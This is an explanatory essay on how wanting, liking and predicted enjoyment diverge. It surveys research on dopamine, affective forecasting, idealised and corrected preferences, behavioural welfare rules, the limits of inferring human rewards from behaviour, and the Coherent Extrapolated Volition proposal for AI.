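People usually feel drawn to things they expect to enjoy and later do enjoy, so they seldom notice that "what I want" can mean what they feel drawn to, what they expect to enjoy or what they will enjoy. But neuroscientists have separated wanting from enjoyment in animals, and psychologists have measured how much people's expectations differ from what they later feel.

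### Rats that liked sugar but didn't seek it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues thought so too, and believed that wanting and liking necessarily went together, until their experiments on rats changed their minds.

To test the idea, they needed to measure a rat's pleasure separately from its motivation. How much a rat eats is a poor measure of pleasure, because it also depends on the rat's motivation to walk over to the food. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a better method, in which researchers put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do.

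Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward circuits. The rats stopped eating and would have starved even with food in front of them. Yet when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but changing dopamine doesn't reliably change how much they seem to like the taste.

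Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means a pull triggered by cues. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from an ordinary desire with a goal in mind. Its strength depends on what a person has learned to associate with the cue and on the state of her dopamine system at that moment. For example, a woman who has decided to skip breakfast can still feel it outside a bakery.

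Wanting something doesn't require a memory of enjoying it. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that put their bodies in a state of salt deficiency. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had always disliked the taste of the salt.

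Edmund Rolls defends a rival theory in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that evolution needed to specify each reward only once, and that this makes an animal both work for the reward and feel something when it gets it. His theory explains well why wanting and liking normally match. It explains the rats that starved less well, unless we assume that the toxin broke a connection that healthy animals rely on. A rat's face shows that it reacts to a taste, but not whether it consciously enjoys it, so the case for separating wanting from pleasure depends partly on people, who can report what they feel.

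### Craving a drug without enjoying it

Much of the human evidence comes from addiction. Repeated use of some drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive to them. According to the theory that Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993, this makes people want the drug more, but not enjoy it more. The sight of a familiar street corner can set off an intense craving in someone who no longer much enjoys the drug. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine produced pleasure, the increased sensitivity would make addicts enjoy each dose more and let them get by on less, which nobody considers an accurate description of addiction.

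In a 1991 experiment by Richard Lamb and colleagues, former heroin users pressed a lever many times for an injection of morphine. They kept pressing it for a dose so low that they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. Marco Leyton and colleagues reported in 2005 that temporarily lowering dopamine in cocaine users reduced their craving for the drug but not the high it gave them. Some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, and many recover when doctors reduce the dose.

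Many addicts also take drugs because they still enjoy them, and many because they want to avoid withdrawal. The Parkinson's patients are useful evidence because most had no history of addiction before their treatment. Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowned his craving, and if this theory is right, he may not even enjoy giving in to it.

Eric Marcus holds that to desire something is to take pleasure in imagining it. But an addict may feel driven towards a drug and take no pleasure in the thought of it. On Marcus's account, this addict doesn't desire the drug. Most people would say that the addict does want it, which favours the view that people can desire something without enjoying the thought of it.

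It is much less clear how often wanting and enjoying separate in everyday choices. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* says they should generally rise and fall together and calls addiction the most prominent exception. A 2010 experiment by Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv offers some evidence of milder exceptions. People who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were also more likely to trade it away once they got it. Missing out seems to have made them want the prize more and like it less. This gives Owen a small reason to doubt that he will enjoy the job, since he missed one promotion before the firm offered it to him.

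Experiments on people have produced contradictory results. In a 2016 review, Eva Pool and colleagues suggested that this is partly because researchers often measure wanting or liking by asking how pleasant people expect something to be. Expected pleasure differs from both the pull of a cue and the enjoyment of the thing itself. A man who watches short videos until two in the morning may feel a strong pull to keep watching, expect little pleasure from the next video and enjoy it even less than he expected. A service that learns from what people watch could not detect this from his viewing record.

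### Predicting how life will feel

People who choose what they expect to enjoy need to predict their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure (a permanent post) or failing to get it. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness of people who had faced the same decision at the same college in the previous ten years. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

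| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Years 1 to 5 after missing tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6 to 10 after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years 6 to 10 after missing tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. The actual difference between those who got it and those who didn't was about half a point, too small to be statistically significant. Their forecasts for the later years were about right.

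Only seven people in the study had missed tenure within the last five years, so the second row is unreliable. Those who missed it may also have cared less about it to begin with. The same article reports a larger comparison among students. The 194 who had never been through a break-up predicted, on average, that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. The 36 who had broken up in the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly more than the 5.27 the first group reported at the time. Students were much better at predicting how happy they would be in a relationship.

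Another study in the article followed the same people over time, so its results can't be explained by differences between people who experience an event and people who only imagine it. Voters leaving a polling station in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month later if George W. Bush won the election for governor of Texas. Voters who opposed him predicted 4.07 but reported 5.33 a month after he won. Their opinion of Bush had also risen, from 2.93 to 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. But the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters again.

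### Why forecasts go wrong

Gilbert and colleagues think people overlook their own ability to feel better about bad events. They call this ability a psychological immune system, and it includes much of what the last section described as self-deception and sour grapes. For example, a man whose fiancée leaves him comes to believe that she was never right for him. He doesn't foresee this when he imagines being left, perhaps because the process works only if he doesn't notice it.

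To test the idea, Gilbert and colleagues told students that they had the worst of three personality types. Some heard that a computer program had classified them, others that a team of highly skilled clinicians had. Students who think well of themselves can dismiss a computer's classification more easily than the clinicians'. Yet students who were only asked to predict their feelings expected to feel about equally bad in both cases, so they seem not to have considered how easily they could dismiss the result.

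This can't explain why people overestimate the pleasure of good events, since nobody needs protecting from those. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, called focalism, which applies to good and bad events alike. Football fans who imagine their team winning think about the game and forget about the deadline at work, the car that needs fixing and the visit from old friends, which will also affect their mood. Wilson and colleagues found in 2000 that fans made more moderate forecasts if they first wrote down how they would spend the days after a game.

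Owen is likely to make both mistakes about the new job. When he imagines it, he pictures himself as head of department and overlooks ordinary moments, such as waiting for a bus with a cold. If he doesn't get the job, he will probably recover faster than he expects, as he did last time.

### A question people misread

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event. If so, people could predict those feelings correctly and still seem mistaken, because researchers compare the predictions with general happiness.

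Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about the result. The wording of the question made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for happiness about the result, and John McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

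The accuracy of the students' predictions appeared to depend heavily on how the question was worded after the election. Students who then rated their general happiness had exaggerated in their predictions, and the correlation between their predictions and their ratings was only 0.30. Among those who rated their feelings about Obama's victory, the correlation was 0.89. In this group, McCain's supporters were as unhappy about the victory as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

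Levine and colleagues also asked people how they had understood the question. Of 99 students who predicted their general happiness after an election, at least three quarters said they thought it was about their happiness with the result. In an experiment on exam grades, two extra questions made the meaning clearer. Students then overestimated their misery at a disappointing grade by only a third as much, and stopped overestimating their pleasure at the other grades. The researchers also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations on average when the later question was general and was asked after a delay, but not at all when it was about the event and was asked immediately.

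Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the review left out studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and lumped together conditions designed to have opposite effects. They also thought the experiments' results had other explanations. For example, people may have read the general question as being about the election because they were focusing too much on it.

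In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the average error for immediate questions about the event from zero to about half a standard deviation. The error was still larger for delayed general questions. They also found that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, which is some evidence against the explanation based on focus. They granted that a clearer question reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

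The review is hard for outsiders to judge because much depends on how each side classified a few studies. The election experiment is more persuasive because everyone in it made predictions about the same event. It suggests that people predict fairly well how they will feel while thinking about something, and that their main mistake is misjudging how often they will think about it.

That is somewhat reassuring, but people making a decision can misread the question too. Owen needs to know how his life will go if he takes the job. If he asks himself how happy he will be but answers with how he will feel when he remembers that he is head of department, he has made the students' mistake, and nobody is there to clarify the question.

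Stutzer and Odermatt (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, tested forecasts about much larger events, using annual surveys of the same people. They compared the life satisfaction people forecast in their first interview after marrying, separating, losing a spouse or a job, or becoming disabled with their actual satisfaction five years later. People made systematic errors, at least partly because they hadn't foreseen how much they would get used to widowhood, unemployment, disability or marriage. Everyone answers the same question about how satisfied they expect to be in five years, which doesn't mention any event, so misreading is a less likely explanation here. But people made these forecasts after the event, so the study doesn't show what they would have predicted beforehand, when some of them still had a choice.

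The same research, reported in idw's *Happiness research* (2019), suggests that people are especially likely to make mistakes when they trade one part of life against another, because they get used to possessions more easily than to social circumstances. Someone who takes a better-paid job with a long commute that keeps her away from her friends may still miss them after she has stopped noticing the extra money.

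### Experiences nobody can imagine in advance

All these forecasts were about events that people could at least picture. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices lead to experiences people can't picture beforehand. For example, nobody can learn what the fruit durian tastes like from a description. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could only learn by having it. Experiences can also be personally transformative, which means that they change what someone cares about most, and becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

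Her argument is aimed at people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in this way, a person has to assign a value to what life as a parent would be like for her.
2. She can't assign that value without knowing what it would be like.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. So she can't choose rationally in this way.

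Expected-utility theory doesn't help, because the values it requires are missing. Katherine, who was considering a second child, was in a better position because she could draw on her experience with her son.

The argument doesn't apply to other reasons for having children. A couple may want to raise a person, or to give their parents a grandchild, whatever being a parent feels like. Paul argues that most people in rich countries are told to ask themselves whether they would find having children fulfilling, and that they can't answer this by introspection.

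The second step is the weakest. Someone can know how good an experience is likely to be without knowing what it is like. For example, a diner can learn from a friend with similar tastes that an unfamiliar dish is delicious. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had information about the man himself, although they expected the opposite. The experiment involved only 25 dates, and a five-minute date rarely changes anyone's values, but the result shows that other people's reports can be a better guide to enjoyment than imagination.

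Richard Pettigrew has shown how to fit such reports into decision theory. A woman who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent can treat that value as one more uncertain fact. Suppose she rates life without children at 6 out of 10. From surveys and from friends who resemble her, she estimates a 70% chance that she would come to value parenthood at 8 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 2. Its expected value is

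0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

so she should have a child, by a narrow margin. If the chance of the good outcome were 60%, the figure would be 5.6 and she should not.

Paul has two answers. The first is that averages describe parents in general, and nobody can say in advance which parents the woman will resemble. This seems to be a problem of degree, since a patient deciding on an operation has the same difficulty and still does better to ask how it went for other patients. The second is that there is something alienated about a person who has always longed for children and gives up the idea because survey results suggest she would be less satisfied. Many people will share that reaction, but it may show only that satisfaction was never her main reason for wanting children.

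### Preferences that change over a life

Statistics help less with Paul's other point, that the experience changes the person who judges it. Suppose all new parents said they were delighted. Paul compares them to people who have become vampires and report that it is wonderful. The vampires are sincere, but one would expect a vampire to enjoy being a vampire, and a woman who now finds the idea of drinking blood revolting may not think their reports settle whether she should become one. Similarly, someone who loves her work and her freedom could know for certain that as a mother she would be happy and care less about her work, and still not know whether to welcome the change. Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

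Preferences also change without any dramatic event, and people seem to underestimate how much. Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported in 2013 that adults of all ages thought they had changed a good deal in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others would pay an average of only $80 for a concert now by the band they had liked best ten years earlier. They may partly have misremembered how different they used to be, but people plausibly overpay for future concerts because they don't know what they will like by then.

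In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to decide together. Each self has a utility function, and the value of a life is a weighted average:

V(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here o is a possible life, u₁ to uₙ are its utilities for the selves who live it, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a woman of 32 is deciding whether to have a child. For simplicity, assume she has only three selves and no doubts about their values.

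| | Having a child | Not having one |
|---|---|---|
| Herself at 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Herself now | 5 | 6 |
| Herself at 50 | 9 | 7 |

The two figures for age 50 come from different possible women, a mother and a woman without children, each rating her own life. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, having a child scores 5.6 and not having one scores 6.7. If she gives the future more weight, using 10%, 30% and 60%, having a child scores 7.1 and not having one scores 6.8, so she should have the child.

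The proposal clarifies what such a person is unsure about, but she still has to work out how much weight to give each self. Pettigrew doesn't think there is one correct set of weights. Roughly, he gives a self more weight the more it shares with the person choosing, which would limit the influence of a future vampire self. He also gives weight to past selves. People do finish degrees and keep promises partly out of loyalty to an earlier self, even if few people of 32 feel bound by what they wanted at 20.

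She also needs a common scale. She can add the mother's 9 and the present woman's 5 only if a point means the same for both, and comparing the two is about as difficult as comparing the satisfaction of two different people.

Another difficulty is that her choice creates one of the selves whose preferences count. Suppose a pill would make her adore counting blades of grass for the rest of her life. Her later selves would give that life the highest possible rating, and if they had enough weight, taking the pill would be the right choice under the formula. Pettigrew can give them very little weight because they share so little with her. But the woman of 32 may also share less than she thinks with the parent she would be at 50. If that parent's happiness deserves more weight than the grass-counter's, it must be because caring for a child is worth more than counting grass, whatever either of them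 prefers.

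## Whether a true preference lies beneath the errors

A professor overestimates how miserable he would be without tenure, and a student names a high price for a keyboard because she has just seen a high number. Both have made something like a mistake, which suggests a way to defend the expression view. Perhaps people do have definite preferences that ignorance and bad reasoning hide. Correcting the errors would then reveal what a person really wants.

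A person's idealised preference is what she would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers and economists have described it in several ways, and they disagree about whether she already has it.

### A better-informed self

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. True preferences are what a person would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians, who want to maximise people's welfare, should count only true preferences. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism or envy, however well informed.

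In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind and sees which of her desires survive. Brandt thought early deprivation can leave people with exaggerated desires. A man who grew up poor might keep piling up money he will never spend, and want it less after repeatedly picturing what he already has and what he is missing. But a desire that took hold early enough might survive every fact, and it would then be rational by Brandt's definition. The procedure can also remove desires that nobody would call mistaken. Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who vividly pictured her companions' digestive systems might lose all wish to eat with other people.

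In 1986 Peter Railton separated the well-informed person from the one who needs advice. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse and clear liquids would make him feel better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons perfectly, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would often give the wrong answer. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a guidebook, since he knows everything in it, but he would want Lonnie to buy one.

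Lonnie's case suits the expression view well, because he already wants to feel better and the facts only tell him how. Other corrections can give a person new values, as when a woman finds out what being a mother is like, and it would be misleading to say that she had those values all along. Someone who hopes to rescue the expression view has to claim that she already prefers what is good for her, but Railton doesn't, because he was only explaining what is good for a person.

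### Advisers who have lived every life

David Sobel asked in 1994 whether anyone could be as well informed as these theories require. To compare two ways of life, an ideal adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions may not be enough to convey this, just as they can't convey the taste of durian, so she may have to live both lives. But her memories of one would affect how she experienced the other. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. An adviser who remembers other lives can't experience life as that person does.

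She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work either, because she would have judged each life by the values that went with it and might not be able to combine those judgments into one. He also worried that such a superior being might see an ordinary person's life much as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

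Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. People's characters affect what they notice and what moves them, so an adviser who fully appreciated both a hermit's life and a politician's would need traits that don't fit together in one person. Rosati also asked why the hermit should care what such an adviser wants for him, even if one could exist.

Defenders can ask less of the adviser. Hanna, who was choosing between a law firm and an orchestra, doesn't need an adviser who has lived every possible life. One who had spent a few years in each job and remembered them accurately would help her a good deal. Rosati herself suggested in 1996 that the idealised conditions should at least be ones whose results a person would care about now, when calm and thinking clearly. That would rule out advice from a being the hermit finds incomprehensible.

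These replies make idealised preferences a more sensible guide, but they don't show that Hanna has only one. An adviser who had tried law first might recommend law, and one who had started with the orchestra might recommend music, even if both knew all the same facts about the two careers.

### The cafeteria and the coffee mug

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a similar idea to public policy. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take the most prominently displayed food. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein recommend that she choose the display that will make customers "better off, as judged by themselves". They think people often make decisions they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities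 and complete self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no true preference for the director to discover. One of their examples is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at various prices. Others chose between a mug and the same sums of money. The median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers.

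Suppose a student, Nadia, would value a mug at $7.12 if told it was already hers, but at $3.12 if asked to choose between the mug and money. Either way she goes home with a mug or some money, so being told she owns the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But it is hard to say which answer is the mistake. She can see the mug and do the arithmetic, and she isn't struggling with temptation. She may exaggerate the loss when she sells, in which case $3.12 is the right figure, or she may not appreciate the mug until she owns it, in which case $7.12 is. If she ignores how the question was put, she still has two figures and no reason to prefer either.

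Some mistakes are much easier to identify. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs confused him, he has made an error. Infante and colleagues accept this because we can safely assume that people want to pay less for the same thing. We can't make a similar assumption about whether someone prefers a mug or five dollars.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" concludes that Thaler and Sunstein's approach implicitly assumes a rational agent inside each person. This agent has consistent preferences, but a psychological shell around it supplies bad information and carries out its decisions badly. On this view, repairing the shell would reveal the agent's preferences. But nobody has offered a psychological account of how the agent forms them, and as Kahneman pointed out in 1996, consistent choices need explaining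 as much as inconsistent ones.

Infante and colleagues question whether the inner agent can be identified with slow, deliberate thinking, which Kahneman contrasts with fast, automatic thinking. They argue that deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. It may not be able to rank everything by itself.

They give the example of Joe, a customer who takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of sound reasoning.

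### Savage corrects himself

Leonard Savage provides a better case for looking beneath people's first answers. He considered a choice between gambles 1 and 2 below and a separate choice between gambles 3 and 4. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets to decide the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
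| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage's first reaction, like many people's, was to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Then he noticed that, within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks. On the remaining 11 tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. His own theory of expected utility therefore required him to prefer both 1 and 3 or both 2 and 4. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. He decided that he wouldn't, so he switched to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

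Infante and colleagues see no reason to think Savage had found the only correct answer. Someone else could accept the same argument but keep gamble 4 and switch to gamble 2. Another person could reject Savage's theory because the certainty of winning half a million dollars seems special to her.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this account, an economist could criticise Savage's first pair of answers because they conflict, however he arrived at them. That seems a good reply to the charge that economists have invented a reasoner inside the person. But the conflict alone doesn't show which answer Savage should give up.

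The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defends correcting errors in people's preferences, though he doesn't think that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. Infante and his co-authors acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. If some pairs stay unranked after every correction, removing Hanna's errors may not settle which option she prefers.

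A doctor may have to choose for an unconscious patient with nothing to go on but the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Some economists have proposed using a formula to remove typical biases, such as giving losses extra weight, so that the answers fit expected-utility theory. Infante and colleagues don't mind the doctor adjusting the answers to make them usable. They object only if the doctor claims that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

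### Counting only the choices that hold up

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. Roughly, they rank x above y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the same approach, pointing out that it avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

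Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the mug ranks above $2 if Nadia would take it over $2 whether she was selling or choosing, and $10 ranks above the mug if she would take the $10 either way. But the rule leaves the mug and $5 unranked, because she would keep a mug she owned rather than sell it for $5, and would take $5 rather than a mug she didn't own yet.

The rule also prevents circular rankings. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Someone offered all three could never choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available, so she would have nothing left to choose. The traveller with circular preferences among three flights has to pick one when he sees them all. If he picks flight C, then A can't rank above C, even though he chose A when he saw only A and C.

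Bernheim and Rangel call their rule the most discerning one that never overrules a choice, but it often gives little guidance. The cafeteria director wanted to know whether to promote cake or fruit. The rule might rank both above yesterday's sandwiches, which nobody takes wherever she puts them, and leave cake and fruit unranked against each other. More research could reduce the guidance further, because each new way of presenting the options can remove a ranking but never add one.

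Under this rule, mistakes that people make consistently also count as preferences. If a customer always chooses the more expensive electricity supplier, that supplier is ranked higher. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest ignoring choices made when something impairs people's attention, grasp of information or ability to do what they intend. This helps with the confused customer, but someone must then decide what counts as impairment.

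An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen shows how hard it can be to tell a true preference from an error. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. One could ignore the late choices because hunger distracts people, but if the snack will also arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry worker may have a better idea of what she will want then than someone who has just had lunch.

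### Two explanations for a cup of tea

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to make a machine learn what people want by watching them, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner. The reward R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and blunders. Behaviour is then

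π = p(R)

where π, the policy, is what the person does in every situation. An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose Jim always takes tea when he can have tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How he chooses | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Jim | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Tea |
| Perverse Jim | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Tea |
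| Indifferent Jim | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Tea |

Perverse Jim hates tea but always chooses what he wants least. Any behaviour can be explained in this way. If −p is the planner that does for any reward what p would do for its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged.

Watching Jim for longer won't reveal his true preference, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him won't reveal it either if his answers are just more behaviour to explain, because perverse Jim would then say he likes tea for the same sort of reason that he drinks it.

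Rational Jim and perverse Jim are about equally simple explanations when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for rational Jim into a program for perverse Jim. Almost anyone would reject perverse Jim as needlessly complicated, but by this measure the rejection gets little support from Occam's razor, the rule scientists often use to choose the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

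The explanation that Jim is indifferent is among the simplest. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Jim's behavior, and this one contains little more. An explanation most people would accept must also identify his mistakes and how large they are. For instance, it might have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

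Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like perverse Jim and indifferent Jim are relatively simple, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated, citing the detail in human judgments about rationality and centuries of failed attempts to reduce those judgments to a simple rule. The proof about perverse Jim is a problem even without that argument, because a machine could choose the wrong one of two equally simple explanations and bring Jim only coffee.

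The machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that cannot be learned from observation. One common assumption is that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. This rules out perverse Jim, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the machine infers that they want the result. A better assumption might be that people are good at simple, familiar choices and worse at complicated ones.

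People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. But their judgments vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

Looking inside a person's head might supply some of what behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her reasoning directly could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, and whether she was trying to win or lose. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, Bob and winning.

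The result matters more for someone like Nadia than for Jim, because reasonable people disagree about how to explain her choices, while few would worry that Jim secretly hates tea. Nadia may value the mug at $3.12 and have a bias when she sells, or value it at $7.12 and have a bias when she chooses. Or she may care about keeping things that are hers and be making no mistake. All three explanations can predict exactly the same choices.

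### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Some AI researchers have proposed idealised preferences as a goal for machines. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what an AI system far more capable than people should try to do. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

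Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one fact to everything that might change Fred's mind. The system would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would reject it if he became the person he hopes to be.

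The system would do this for all of humanity and act only where the results agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it cautious:

- **Spread:** the prediction could come out in several ways, as when nobody can tell which career Hanna would choose.
- **Muddle:** a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
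- **Distance:** his present self would find the extrapolated wish hard to understand.

Doubts about whether people have a true preference matter less when the extrapolated wish is used as a warning. If people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp, Yudkowsky wouldn't have the system fill the world with it, but he might have it stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he would want the system to fail visibly and safely.

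This answers part of the objection that people have no single true preference, because the system wouldn't have to invent one for Hanna. It could leave both careers open and wait for her to decide. But as with Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the more cautious the system is, the fewer questions it can settle. It would also need to know which of Fred's thoughts were errors. Yudkowsky wants it to use Fred's own standards for this, but it would first have to infer them from his brain or his behaviour, which requires assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

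Tarleton (2010), in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defends the proposal as a way to avoid programming a particular moral theory into a machine. Philosophers haven't agreed on one, so a system that found out what goals people would want on reflection might be safer. The page on the proposal in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong lists two main problems: it would be extremely hard to carry out, and human values might not converge. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson later pointed out that the proposal resembles the ideal advisers Sobel had criticised. They thought it might escape his objections if the system consulted many versions of a person, somewhat like a parliament, instead of one version who had lived every life.

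Yudkowsky himself wrote that his essay had gone out of date within two days and that he might scrap the whole idea the next year. He realised he had been confusing a world people might like to live in with a first step towards finding out what they wanted, and he decided that the system should be only the first step. It could replace itself with something else if that was humanity's volition.

Yudkowsky also accepted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the system, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off. But he was sure that even a good future would contain things that horrify people today, much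 as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. The judge would have to decide whether he was horrified because the outcome was bad or because he lacked information that would change his mind.

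## Training AI systems on human comparisons

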